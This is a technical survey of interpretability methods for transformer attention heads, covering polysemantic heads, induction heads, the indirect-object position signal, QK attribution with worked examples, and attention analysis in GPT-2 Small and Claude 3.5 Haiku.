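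This confirms that head 10.2 is involved in both tasks. However, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out that removing a head shows that it is important, not what function it serves. Treating the two tasks as separate jobs for the head is still a judgment based on how different they look.

### From unrelated features to a polysemantic head

The survey's conclusion depends on the inference that a head does several unrelated things if its top ten features look unrelated. There are good reasons to doubt that this is always true.

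Tasks that look different can share a mechanism. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) compared the indirect-object task with one in which the model has to name an object's colour. In both, the model detects a repeated word and uses the repetition to decide what to copy. The repetition marks the token to copy in the colour task and the token to ignore in the indirect-object task.

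Features that look unrelated to a reader can also have nearly the same effect on a head. A head works in far fewer dimensions than the residual stream, so its matrices can map very different directions close together. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) describe a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that maps nearly perpendicular features close together, and their best guess is that the head has a single job. They also point out that a dictionary splits an operation such as copying into many features, because each feature can write in only one direction. A head with one general operation can therefore have a long and varied list of features.

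Head 10.7 in GPT-2 Small is a useful case because researchers have also studied it without SAEs. Wang and colleagues found that it works against the correct name in the indirect-object task, and speculated that it helps the model hedge. *Copy Suppression* later found that the head has one main role across the whole training distribution. If earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, the head weakens that prediction. This behavior explained 76.9% of the head's effect. The SAE for layer 10 contains features that suppress a token from earlier in the text, and head 10.7 is their main contributor. Such features would look unrelated if each were described by the token it suppresses, so a more general description is needed to show their common role.

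Kissane and colleagues had the same difficulty with head 5.10. All ten of its top features track a passage's topic and promote related words. The researchers counted the head as polysemantic because some of the topics were unrelated, but they acknowledge that it could be a general context head with a single role.

They nevertheless describe their 90% figure as a lower bound. They argue that one unrelated feature is enough to show that a head has more than one role, while ten related features can't rule out other roles further down the list. The second claim is sound, because ten features are a small sample from a large dictionary, and ranking them can hide a head's less prominent roles. The first assumes that features a person judges to be unrelated are also unrelated in the head's computation. That can be false, so the 90% could be too high as well as too low.

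The ranking has two further weaknesses. It always returns ten features, even for a head that contributes little to any of them. The notes on head 1.8, for example, describe its attribution as very weak. The ranking also misses features that several heads write together. No head scored above 0.18 for the feature that is active after "Dave", so that feature is unlikely to appear on a list of features that belong mainly to one head.

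Most heads in GPT-2 Small probably perform several jobs, since 118 of them weren't close to having a single theme. The exact percentage is less meaningful because it depends on how broadly the person labelling the features defines a job.

### Long and short prefixes

Models have many induction heads that seem to do the same thing. GPT-2 Small has two in layer 5 alone, heads 5.1 and 5.5. Kissane and colleagues compared the top features of the two heads and found that those of head 5.1 were active mainly where at least two tokens in a row had been repeated. In a text of the form "A B C … A B", such a feature predicts C. For head 5.5, one matching token seemed to be enough.

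They then tested this difference directly on the heads' attention patterns, using the induction score, which is the average attention a head gives to the token that induction would predict next. On sequences of random tokens, head 5.1 scored below 0.3 when one token matched and above 0.7 with longer matches. Head 5.5 already scored about 0.7 when one token matched.

The second test used examples of long matches from the training data, with the earlier of the two matching tokens replaced by a random one so that only one token still matched. Head 5.1's score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still scored 0.43. In a random sample of text, head 5.1 also mostly attended to tokens after long matches, and head 5.5 to tokens after short ones.

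This result has the strongest support of any in the survey. The features only suggested the hypothesis, and the evidence for it doesn't depend on the SAE. There were also signs of both kinds of induction head in GPT-2 Medium, a larger model. But earlier work found long-prefix induction in both induction heads of a two-layer model without MLPs, so not every model divides the work this way. Heads 5.1 and 5.5 attend in different contexts because of their QK circuits. Their output features are therefore active in different contexts too, but these features don't show how head 5.1 checks for a second matching token.

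### The position signal in the indirect-object task

In sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", a position signal and a token signal steer GPT-2 Small away from the repeated name. According to *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, the best linear prediction of the logit difference weights the position signal at 2.31 and the token signal at 0.99.

Wang and colleagues had traced the position signal to the induction and duplicate-token heads. They replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences with a different position signal. This had at least 88% of the effect of doing the same to the S-inhibition heads, which pass the signal on. Using sentences with a different repeated name in the same position had less than 8% of the effect. They didn't determine how the heads represent position. The signal might have been a count from the start of the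 text, the distance between the two mentions of "John", or the order of the names.

Kissane and colleagues first checked which of their SAEs preserved the model's performance on this task. Those for layers 1 to 6 did, but the others had noticeable errors, so the team couldn't trace the whole task through features. They concentrated on layer 5, which contains induction heads, and removed its features one at a time at the second "John". Hundreds of features were active there on at least one prompt, but only three lowered the average logit difference by more than 0.2 when removed.

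All three features are active on repeated tokens and depend on the word "and". Two are active when the earlier copy of the token came before "and", as in "John and Mary". The third is active when it came after, as in "Mary and John". This suggested that the position signal is simply whether the repeated name came before or after "and". That would have been hard to see from the heads alone, because an induction head shows the ordinary induction pattern in both kinds of sentence, attending from the second "John" to the token after the first one.

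To test the idea without SAEs, they ran the model on an altered sentence, took the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second mention of the repeated name, and inserted them into a run on the original sentence. They measured the result on a scale where 100% is the original logit difference and 0% is the difference after replacing those outputs with zeros.

The first version of the experiment combined three changes: it replaced all the names, added text at the start, and added text between the two mentions of the repeated name. The repeated name stayed on the same side of "and", and 93% of the logit difference survived. This rules out position counted from the start of the text and distance between the mentions as the main signal. It also agrees with the earlier finding that the name itself matters little at this stage.

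The first test can't separate the role of "and" from the order of the names, because the name before "and" is always the first one. The second test therefore kept the names in the same order and replaced "and" with "alongside", and only 43% of the logit difference remained. With five other replacements, the figure ranged from 29% for "including" to 68% for "plus".

These results are good evidence that the signal depends on "and", but they don't fully support the stronger hypothesis that it depends only on the name's position relative to "and". About a third to two thirds of the effect usually remained without "and". The model may treat words such as "plus" as partial substitutes, or it may also represent the order of the names. Some of the drop could even be due to the altered sentences being unusual English, rather than to the missing "and".

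*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) independently used SAEs on the same task and found features that closely match the known groups of heads. It also found features related to "and", but Kissane and colleagues also tested their effect and compared alternative explanations. *MIB* still defines the position signal as whether the repeated name came first or second. On the standard sentences, this definition and the one based on "and" give identical answers, so a method can score well on the benchmark without identifying which one the model uses.

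## Attention scores as sums over pairs of features

Direct feature attribution treats the attention pattern as fixed, so it can't show why a head attended to one token rather than another. QK attribution addresses this by writing an attention score as a sum of contributions from pairs of features, one at the query position and one at the key position. Kamath and colleagues named the method in 2025, although others had already used the same expansion.

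A head computes its attention scores from the residual stream as it enters the attention layer, so researchers need features for that input. An attention output SAE can't provide them because it decomposes the heads' outputs.

### Multiplying out the score

Let $f_m$ be the activation of feature $m$ at the query position $i$, and $g_n$ the activation of feature $n$ at the key position $j$. An SAE trained on the residual stream splits both vectors into features, a bias and an error:

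$$x_i = \sum_m f_m d_m + b + \varepsilon_i, \qquad x_j = \sum_n g_n d_n + b + \varepsilon_j$$

For any two vectors $u$ and $v$, define their interaction in a head as

$$B(u, v) = \frac{u^\top W_{QK}\, v}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

The attention score is then $B(x_i, x_j)$. Because $B$ is linear in its first vector, substituting for $x_i$ gives three parts:

$$s_{ij} = \sum_m f_m\, B(d_m, x_j) + B(b, x_j) + B(\varepsilon_i, x_j)$$

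$B$ is also linear in its second vector. Substituting for $x_j$ in the first two parts, and writing $\hat{x}_i = x_i - \varepsilon_i$ for the reconstruction, gives the full decomposition:

$$
\begin{aligned}
s_{ij} ={}& \sum_m \sum_n f_m\, g_n\, B(d_m, d_n) && \text{(feature with feature)} \\
&+ \sum_m f_m\, B(d_m, b) + \sum_n g_n\, B(b, d_n) + B(b, b) && \text{(bias terms)} \\
&+ B(\hat{x}_i, \varepsilon_j) + B(\varepsilon_i, x_j) && \text{(error terms)}
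\end{aligned}
$$

The sum equals the attention score exactly because the derivation uses only the distributive law. Like the SAE equation, this equality holds however large the errors are, so researchers have to measure how much of a score comes from the error terms.

The bias term $B(b, d_n)$ raises a head's attention score at positions where feature $n$ is active, whatever the current token is. Ignoring normalisation and position encoding, the bias term $B(d_m, b)$ adds the same amount to the score at every key position. This amount cancels out in the softmax, which depends only on differences between scores.

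Some models, including GPT-2, also add bias vectors to the queries and keys. *Handling Bias and RoPE in QK Attention with a Unified Geometric View* shows how to fold these into the residual stream. If $b_Q$ is the query bias and $W_Q^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $W_Q$, then $W_Q(x_i + W_Q^{+} b_Q) = W_Q x_i + b_Q$ whenever the rows of $W_Q$ are linearly independent. The term $W_Q^{+} b_Q$ can then be added to the SAE's bias on the query side, and the key side works the same way.

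With 100 active features at each position, the first line of the decomposition has 10,000 terms for one head and one pair of tokens. Kamath and colleagues sort the terms by magnitude and read the descriptions of the features in the largest ones.

### A worked example

Suppose two features are active at the query position, with activations 3 and 1, and the bias and error terms are zero. The interactions $B(d_m, d_n)$, which already include the division by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, are:

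$$\begin{bmatrix} 0.5 & -0.2 \\ 0.1 & 0.4 \end{bmatrix}$$

Rows stand for query features and columns for key features. At position A the key features have activations 2 and 1, which gives these contributions:

| Position A | Key feature 1 | Key feature 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query feature 1 | 3 × 2 × 0.5 = 3.0 | 3 × 1 × (−0.2) = −0.6 | 2.4 |
| Query feature 2 | 1 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 | 1 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 | 0.6 |
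| Total | 3.2 | −0.2 | 3.0 |

The score at A is 3.0. At position B the key features have activations 0 and 4, so key feature 1 contributes nothing. Key feature 2 contributes −2.4 when paired with query feature 1 and 1.6 when paired with query feature 2, for a score of −0.8. If A and B are the only positions available, the softmax gives A about 98% of the attention.

The interaction between query feature 1 and key feature 2 is −0.2 at both positions, because it depends only on the head's weights and the two feature directions. Luger and colleagues call such numbers virtual weights. The pair's contribution depends on the prompt, and is −0.6 at A and −2.4 at B. Ranking pairs by weight can therefore give quite a different order from ranking them by contribution. For example, the pair with the largest weight, 0.5, contributes nothing at B, where the largest contribution comes from a pair whose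 weight is less than half as large.

Comparing weights across features makes sense only if the feature directions share a common length, as they usually do in an SAE.

The totals in the table are marginal contributions. Key feature 1 has a marginal contribution of 3.2, which is how much the score would fall if that feature were absent from position A and nothing else changed. The score would then be −0.2, and A's share of the attention would fall to about 65%.

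Marginal contributions make a shorter list than pairs do, but they can hide cancellation between pairs. Key feature 2 has a marginal contribution of −0.2 at A because its two pairs contribute −0.6 and 0.4. The query-side totals and the key-side totals each add up to the whole score, so adding totals from both sides counts pairs twice. For example, removing query feature 1 and key feature 1 together lowers the score by 2.6, but their marginal contributions add up to 5.6.

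### Why the rank can exceed one

If a score came from a single match between one kind of query feature and one kind of key feature, the table of contributions would have rank one. Each row would be a multiple of the others, and we could calculate every entry from the totals. With the totals above, the top left entry would be 2.4 × 3.2 / 3.0 = 2.56. It is actually 3.0, and the two rows aren't multiples of each other, so this table has rank two.

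A higher rank usually means that several matches contribute independently. Kamath and colleagues report an attention score in Claude 3.5 Haiku where two kinds of query feature each contributed through a different kind of key feature, with only weak cross terms. A list of marginal contributions would have shown all four kinds of feature, but not which query features paired with which key features.

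The number of dimensions in the head limits the rank, because $W_{QK}$ maps everything through a space of $d_{\text{head}}$ dimensions. The singular value decomposition makes those channels explicit:

$$W_{QK} = \sum_{k=1}^{d_{\text{head}}} \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top$$

Each channel $k$ pairs a direction $u_k$ on the query side with a direction $v_k$ on the key side, with strength $\sigma_k$. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, use these channels in place of SAE features. They split the residual stream by the component that wrote each part, such as an earlier head or MLP layer, and then split each part by channel. Their terms also add up to the exact score, with no SAE reconstruction error.

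On the indirect-object task and two others, most of the signals Franco and colleagues traced used a single channel. However, the channels aren't trained to be readable. The researchers had a language model describe the signals from the indirect-object task and tested whether each description picked out the right passages better than chance. The descriptions did so for 63% of signals in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

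A large interaction between two features doesn't always reflect a meaningful relation between them. Lee and colleagues trained single attention heads on an artificial task in which two hidden variables, each with several coordinates, determined which token the head should attend to. When the head had enough dimensions for both variables, the interaction matrix was nearly diagonal, so each coordinate interacted mostly with its own counterpart. With too few dimensions, unrelated coordinates interacted as well. Lee and colleagues suggest that the softmax makes this interference tolerable, since the correct token only has to score higher than the others.

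### Normalisation

The derivation so far assumes that a head reads the residual stream directly, but most models normalise it first. In a common version, the model divides the vector by its root mean square and multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale. Only the division is nonlinear, because the divisor depends on the whole vector. On a given prompt the divisor is a known number $r_i$, so it can serve as a constant. Each feature direction then becomes

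$$\tilde{d}_m = \frac{\gamma \odot d_m}{r_i}$$

where $\gamma$ holds the learned scales and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The bias and the error change in the same way, and the terms still add up to the score. Kamath and colleagues handle normalisation by linearising it like this, and if the normalisation layer adds a bias of its own they fold it into the bias term.

However, contributions then no longer predict exactly what would happen if a feature were missing. Suppose a layer divides vectors by their length, and two perpendicular features have activations 3 and 4. The vector has length 5, so the activations become 0.6 and 0.8. Without the second feature, the first would become 1.0. The attribution holds the divisor at 5, so it doesn't account for this change. In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge and colleagues caution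 that holding a nonlinear step constant is trivial unless the step barely varies or has its own explanation.

### Position

GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token embedding, so information about position is part of the residual stream. Ge and colleagues keep this vector as a separate term. Most newer models instead use rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by angles proportional to its position. As *Why Attention Patterns Exist* (2026) explains, only the distance between the two positions then matters. The matrix in the score becomes

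$$W_{QK}^{(i-j)} = W_Q^\top R_{i-j} W_K$$

where $R_{i-j}$ is the rotation for a distance of $i-j$ tokens. The derivation goes through unchanged with this matrix, but a pair of features no longer has one fixed interaction. It has one for every distance.

How much the distance matters depends on which of the head's dimensions the features use. Rotary encoding groups the dimensions into pairs and rotates each pair at its own speed. *HiSA* (2026) splits the score exactly into one part for each pair $l$, which, before the division by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, amounts to

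$$\sum_l \lVert q^{(l)} \rVert\, \lVert k^{(l)} \rVert \cos\!\left( \varphi_l + (i-j)\,\theta_l \right)$$

Here $q^{(l)}$ and $k^{(l)}$ are the parts of the query and key in that pair before rotation, $\varphi_l$ is the angle between them, and $\theta_l$ is the rotation per token. The content of the two tokens determines $\varphi_l$ and the lengths of $q^{(l)}$ and $k^{(l)}$, while position enters only through the rotation.

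The fastest pair of dimensions rotates by one radian per token. If two features align in that pair and contribute 1.0 at distance zero, they contribute about −0.99 at a distance of three tokens. In a head with 128 dimensions and the common rotary base of 10,000, the slowest pair rotates by about 0.0001 radians per token, so the same contribution is still 0.99 at a distance of 1,000 tokens. A head can therefore use fast pairs to attend to a nearby token at an exact offset and slow pairs to match content over long distances.

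*Handling Bias and RoPE in QK Attention with a Unified Geometric View* shows how to keep a single matrix by applying the rotation to the token vectors instead. This is convenient for studying a head's channels, but the dependence on position remains, because each feature's direction now changes with its token's position.

### Feature pairs in GPT-2 Small

Ge and colleagues applied the expansion to GPT-2 Small in 2024. They decomposed everything that earlier components had written into the residual stream, instead of training one SAE on the stream at each layer. They used SAEs for the embeddings and attention outputs and transcoders for the MLP layers, so each term in a score shows which layers wrote the two features.

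One of their examples is induction head 5.1 on the text "Video in WebM support: Your browser doesn't support HTML5 video in WebM." At the second "Web", the head attends to the first "M" and copies it forward. The feature pairs that contributed most to the attention score combined a query-side feature for the token "Web" with a key-side feature for "the previous token was Web". The key-side feature came mainly from head 2.2, a previous-token head. The pairs therefore recover the known two-step induction mechanism on a single prompt.

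The reported pairs don't fully explain this head, because they cover only the match on "Web". Kissane and colleagues found that head 5.1 attends strongly only when at least two tokens in a row match, as they do in the example, where "in" comes before "Web" both times.

Another head, 1.1, attends to square brackets whatever the current token is. Ge and colleagues traced this mainly to an interaction between a constant bias and the key-side features for "[" and "]". The head carries information about the brackets to later tokens, where it helps activate a feature for being inside square brackets.

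On the indirect-object task, the same name-mover heads find the right name in two versions of a sentence, but through different features. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", the token "Mary" has a feature for a name or thing that follows "and". The query at the last token has a matching feature, built from the information that "and" came after the first "John". The heads attend to "Mary" because these two features interact. If the sentence starts with "When Mary and John" instead, "Mary" no longer follows "and", so the match involves a feature for the first mention of a seemingly important name or object.

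This fits Kissane and colleagues' finding that the model's position signal depends on "and". But Ge and colleagues call their interpretation non-rigorous, and it comes from attribution on one sentence of each kind. They also acknowledge that their analysis is input-specific and might not carry over to other inputs.

Kamath and colleagues turned the expansion into a general tool and applied it to induction, multiple-choice questions and several other behaviours in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used a single residual-stream SAE at each layer, because errors build up across layers when the features come from separate components. The terms in their expansion therefore don't directly show which earlier layer wrote a feature.

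### Interactions from the weights alone

The interactions $B(d_m, d_n)$ don't depend on any text, so researchers can also compute them for a whole dictionary without running the model. The forum post *attention feature tables in gemma 2 residual streams*, written soon after Google released the Gemma Scope SAEs, did this for layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B. The dictionary has about 16,000 features, so the table for each head has around 268 million interactions.

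Many of the largest entries in the tables pair a feature with itself. Others form groups of four, like this one from head 7:

| | Key: conditional phrases or questions | Key: terms for performance metrics |
|---|---|---|
| **Query: conditional phrases or questions** | 0.328 | −0.327 |
| **Query: terms for performance metrics** | −0.324 | 0.322 |

The post calls such groups mutual exclusion. The four numbers form a 2×2 matrix of almost exactly rank one, so they describe a single relation in which the two features act as opposite ends of one axis for this head. The table can't show whether the head's matrices create that opposition or whether the two directions were already nearly opposite in the residual stream.

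Some pairs of different features make sense, such as legal terms with political figures, but others don't, such as restaurant reviews with user preferences and session management. The post describes the QK tables as harder to interpret than similar tables for the OV circuit, and attributes this partly to poor feature labels and a small dictionary.

The tables also leave out the rotary encoding, which is equivalent to setting the distance between tokens to zero, so strictly they describe a token attending to itself. This is a serious gap for head 0 in the same layer, which the author thinks is mostly a previous-token head.

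Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, used weight-only interactions to survey features in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each head, they simulated attention by applying a softmax to each query feature's interactions with every feature in the dictionary, as if each of those features were a separate token. They then counted the features that met either of two definitions in at least one head. A query specialist gives more than 95% of its simulated attention to ten key features. A key hub receives, on average, more than 25% of the simulated attention of each of the ten query features that attend to it most.

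| Model | Query specialists | Key hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 39.5% | 2.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 53.8% | 6.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.8% | 0.9% |

These percentages depend heavily on the thresholds. Lowering the threshold for query specialists from 95% to 25% raises Llama's share from 9.8% to 28.8%. The pattern across layers is more stable. In the Gemma models, the counts rise and fall in a two-layer cycle, which matches the models' alternation between attending to nearby tokens and to the whole text. Llama doesn't alternate in this way, and its counts show no such cycle.

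Liu and Deng also tested whether the flagged features affect attention when the model runs. They removed each one on the prompt where it was most active and compared the effect with that of removing an unflagged feature of similar length at the same token. Removing a query specialist changed the attention pattern more in at least 93% of pairs at every layer tested, typically by a factor of about 100. For key hubs the figure was at least 88%, with typical factors between 9 and 37. The absolute effect of removing a key hub was small, typically changing the average attention from later tokens by 0.3 percentage points or less, although that average includes many tokens for which the hub may have been irrelevant.

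This is good evidence that weights can identify features that matter to a head, but weaker evidence that the interactions are accurate, because the test measured each feature's overall effect on attention and not its effect through particular feature pairs. The equations also omit rotary encoding, which all three models use.

Normalisation must also be approximated, because without a prompt there is no divisor to hold fixed. Liu and Deng instead normalise each feature direction separately. This mostly preserved the ranking of features obtained without normalisation, with average rank correlations between 0.88 and 0.99 across the layers they sampled in Gemma-2-9B. They did not compare it with the normalisation that the model applies to real text.

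The simulated competition also differs from attention in a real prompt, where each token's active features compete as a group and most of the dictionary is absent. Liu and Deng suggest that competition across the whole dictionary may partly explain Llama's low counts, because its dictionary has twice as many features as Gemma-2-9B's. They also suggest that a larger dictionary may split one feature into several weaker ones, each with a proportionally smaller interaction. Their derivation of this effect leaves out normalisation, but they normalise each direction separately in their measurements. Two parallel pieces of a feature would then have the same interactions as the whole, so only a split into different directions could lower the scores.

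## Why heads attended where they did in Claude 3.5 Haiku

QK attribution can break any attention score into contributions from pairs of features, but a large model computes a score for every head and every pair of tokens. To find the scores that mattered for a particular answer, Kamath and colleagues combined the method in July 2025 with attribution graphs, which Ameisen and colleagues had introduced that March to map how features influence one another on a single prompt.

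### What an attribution graph leaves out

An attribution graph has four kinds of node: the active features of a cross-layer transcoder, the token embeddings, the transcoder's errors and the output logits. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ has the value

$$E_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection on this prompt. Because Ameisen and colleagues freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation divisors, the edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold that determines whether it activates.

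Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers keep only the nodes and edges that most influence the answer. This typically removes about nine in ten nodes and reduces the amount of behaviour the graph explains by a fifth.

As with direct feature attribution, the weights are frozen, so a graph can show that the model copied "Sally" but not why a head attended to it. Each edge also sums the contributions of all the heads, so a reader can't see which heads carried the information.

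For some prompts this omits the most important step. One multiple-choice question asks when World War II ended and gives 1945 as option B. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature active on tokens following "(b)", but doesn't show how the model chose that option. Ameisen and colleagues called their graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku and found them satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Reasons for failure include missing attention, reconstruction errors and graphs too complex to read.

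Other researchers still accept this limitation. *DifFRACT* (2026) holds attention patterns fixed when tracing circuits in the image generator FLUX.1, and describes explaining those patterns as a separate, harder problem.

### Which heads carried a connection

Information can travel from "Sally" to the last token through one head. It can also pass through one head to a token in between, and from there through another head in a later layer. The number of possible routes grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features.

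In a model with 12 heads per layer, information can pass through any of the 12 heads at each layer or skip them all along the residual stream, which makes 13 options. Five layers allow $13^5$, or about 371,000, routes, and ten layers allow about 138 billion, not counting the choice of tokens along the way. Calculating the total strength of a connection takes little compute because one backward pass sums all the routes at once, but dividing that total among the heads takes a lot because it means treating the routes separately.

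Kamath and colleagues avoided the problem by training SAEs on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between features in adjacent layers. Several heads in one layer can still carry the same edge, but a chain of heads can't, because the information reaches another set of features after every layer. Attention output SAEs or multi-token transcoders could also break up the chains, but their reconstruction errors would be larger.

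With edges this short, the part that passes through attention is a sum with one term for each head. Each term is a head loading:

$$\text{loading}_h = a_s\, a_t \left( d_t^\top W_{OV}^{(h)}\, d_s \right) A^{(h)}_{ts}$$

Here $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the activations of the source and target features, $d_s$ and $d_t$ are their decoder directions, and $A^{(h)}_{ts}$ is head $h$'s attention from the target's token to the source's token. The part in brackets measures how strongly the head's OV circuit turns the source feature into the target feature.

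Suppose the activations are 2 and 1.5, so their product is 3, and three heads could carry the edge:

| Head | OV connection | Attention | Loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.90 | 3 × 0.40 × 0.90 = 1.08 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.04 | 3 × 0.50 × 0.04 = 0.06 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.90 | 3 × 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.05 |

Head A's loading is about 90% of the edge, so its attention is the one to explain. Head B has a stronger OV connection but barely attends to the source token, while head C attends to that token but writes almost nothing in the target's direction.

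This formula uses the target feature's decoder direction, unlike direct feature attribution, which uses a feature's encoder weights. Kamath and colleagues treat an SAE's encoder only as a tool for finding activations. As a result, one can use the loadings to rank heads, but they don't add up to the target feature's activation.

The design makes MLP layers harder to handle because an edge between two residual-stream SAEs may pass through the original, nonlinear MLP, whereas a transcoder replaces the MLP with features that have linear connections. Kamath and colleagues approximate the MLP with its gradient, which describes the effect of a very small change in the source feature.

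Gradient-based attributions can mispredict the effect of larger changes. Suppose a ReLU neuron receives 1 from each of two features and has a bias of −1, so its output is 1. Each feature gets an attribution of 1, and removing either one lowers the output by 1. But removing both also lowers it by 1, even though their attributions add up to 2. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that attributions through MLPs may be uninterpretable or apply only to the exact prompt.

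Researchers can now also build graphs with attention nodes for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University has added interpretable attention components to graphs that already used MLP transcoders. Neuronpedia, a public site for exploring model features, can generate these graphs.

### From a connection to a test

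For each prompt, Kamath and colleagues followed roughly the same steps:

1. Choose a connection between two tokens that matters for the answer.
2. Find the heads with the highest loadings on it.
3. List the feature pairs that contribute most to those heads' attention scores.
4. Read the features' labels and form a hypothesis about why the heads attended there.

Ge and colleagues skipped the second step in their work on GPT-2 Small because earlier research on the indirect-object task had already identified the important heads. Nobody had a comparable list of heads for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

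In several cases Kamath and colleagues then tested the hypothesis by steering, which means changing a feature's activation and letting the model continue. They could restrict the change to the keys or queries of chosen heads, while the heads' OV circuits and the rest of the model still received the original activation. If the answer still changes, the feature must have acted through those heads' attention.

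Steering can show that a direction in the model's activations matters, but not that its label is correct. A feature labelled "name of aunt or uncle" could represent something broader, such as any relative's name, and the experiment on "Aunt Sally" might still give the same result.

Kamath and colleagues call the cases their first attempts at applying the method, and some of the prompts come from the March paper's list of failures. The cases therefore show what the method can find but don't measure how often it succeeds. The researchers label heads by what they do on one prompt, and generally expect the same heads to do other things on other prompts.

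### Aunt Sally

In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, where the model repeats the name after a second "Aunt", a small set of heads connected the first "Sally" to the answer. Their attention scores seemed to combine a general preference for names with a more specific match to names of aunts and uncles.

To test the specific match, Kamath and colleagues selected heads with high loadings between the two tokens, roughly 3–10% of the heads in the model. They scaled down the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally" only within these heads' QK circuits. When they removed the features completely, the model predicted generic aunt names instead of repeating "Sally".

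This is strong evidence that the features draw attention to "Sally", because the heads' OV circuits could still read everything stored at that token. The model still predicted a name suitable for an aunt, so the steering removed the connection to this particular text without damaging the model's general tendency to predict a name.

The researchers had to steer so many heads partly because others seem to compensate. When they froze the attention patterns of all the heads they weren't steering, they could produce the same effect by steering fewer than half as many heads. They suspect that if one head stops attending to "Sally", a head in a later layer starts to, much as backup heads take over in GPT-2 Small. The freezing result fits this explanation, since a head with a frozen pattern can't start attending to a new token, but they haven't studied the effect in detail.

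Induction also depends on an earlier step, in which information about "Aunt" moves to the first "Sally". Many edges connected these two tokens, and most seemed to link an "Aunt" feature to a "last token was Aunt" feature. Nearly all the strong edges ran through the same heads.

The attention scores in these heads came mainly from query-side "first name" features paired with key-side features for a title before a name, which are active on words such as "Aunt" and "Mr." A head could also perform this step using position alone, by always attending to the previous token. Kamath and colleagues inferred the role of the feature pairs from attributions and feature labels, and did not test it by steering.

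The match between titles and first names can't be the whole explanation. If a text mentions several people with titles, a first name should attend to the most recent title, but these features don't distinguish that title from earlier ones. Position probably matters, but the researchers left its role for later work.

### Aunt Mary Sue

A longer name shows how several matches can contribute to one attention score. The model completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary" with "Sue". The heads' attention to the first "Sue" came largely from two separate kinds of feature pair:

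| | Key: token after "Mary" | Key: name of aunt/uncle |
|---|---|---|
| **Query: "Mary"** | strong | weak |
| **Query: name of aunt/uncle** | weak | strong |

The strong pair in the top row is ordinary induction. The strong pair in the bottom row matches a category and would apply to any aunt's or uncle's name. Both favour "Sue" on this prompt, so we can't tell from the model's answer alone how much it relies on each. Steering each pair separately could show this, but the evidence for this case consists of attributions.

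Kamath and colleagues call even this picture a "dramatic oversimplification" because several other kinds of pair also contributed. One paired the query-side bias with general name features on the key side, which suggests that these heads generally tend to attend to names.

### French antonyms

The model completes the French sentence "Le contraire de 'petit' est" ("The opposite of 'small' is") with "grand" ("big"). The March attribution graph contained edges from features for smallness to features for largeness. The team guessed that "opposite heads" were reversing the meaning, but couldn't confirm it.

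The forum post *antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models* provides some independent evidence for heads of this kind. It reports that models of various sizes and architectures have heads whose OV circuits map "hot" to "cold" and "true" to "false". Such a head would apply the same reversal wherever it attended, which would be unhelpful in most sentences, so its QK circuit has to make it attend mainly when an opposite is needed.

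According to the head loadings, a limited set of heads carried the edges from smallness to largeness in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The features that contributed to their attention included "opposite" features on the query side and "adjective" features on the key side. Kamath and colleagues concluded that the model combines at least two mechanisms.

Inhibiting the "opposite" features in the queries made the model much less likely to give the French word for "large". The model began to predict "petit" itself and French words of similar meaning, such as "peu" and "faible". Inhibiting the "adjective" features in the keys had a similar but smaller effect.

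These experiments show that the "opposite" features help switch on the reversal. Without them, the model still carries the idea of smallness to the answer but no longer reverses it. The loadings, which measure how far each head's OV circuit turns one feature into the other, are the evidence that the heads themselves perform the reversal. That part of the explanation depends on correct labels for the "small" and "large" features.

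*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a similar case in another model. Of the five features that contributed most to one head's query, one was active on words expressing opposition or contrast, and the others concerned quantities and comparisons. Here too, features for the relation itself helped determine where the head attended, as well as features for the words it connects.

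### Choosing an answer

The World War II question offers 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. Ameisen and colleagues already knew that the model's choice depended on attention, because freezing the attention patterns kept the answer from changing. They had also found three features that seemed to mark the correct option. Activating these features on option C made the model answer "C".

The researchers didn't know whether these "correct answer" features affected the keys of the heads involved, or whether matching query features existed. They suspected that the letter "B" is first copied to "1945", where a "correct answer" feature is active. A head at the end of the prompt would then attend to "1945" because of that feature and copy the letter from there. But the model might instead give "B" and "1945" a shared internal label and use it to attend directly to "B".

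Kamath and colleagues found that a fairly small set of heads carried the connections from option B to the answer, and that "correct answer" features on the key side contributed to these heads' attention. Luger and colleagues identified the main query-side feature that interacts with them as one for being about to answer a multiple-choice question. Once a head attends to the correct option, its OV circuit copies the option's letter.

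The "correct answer" features also interacted with the query-side bias, so these heads seem to tend somewhat to attend to correct answers at all times, and more strongly when the model needs to pick an option.

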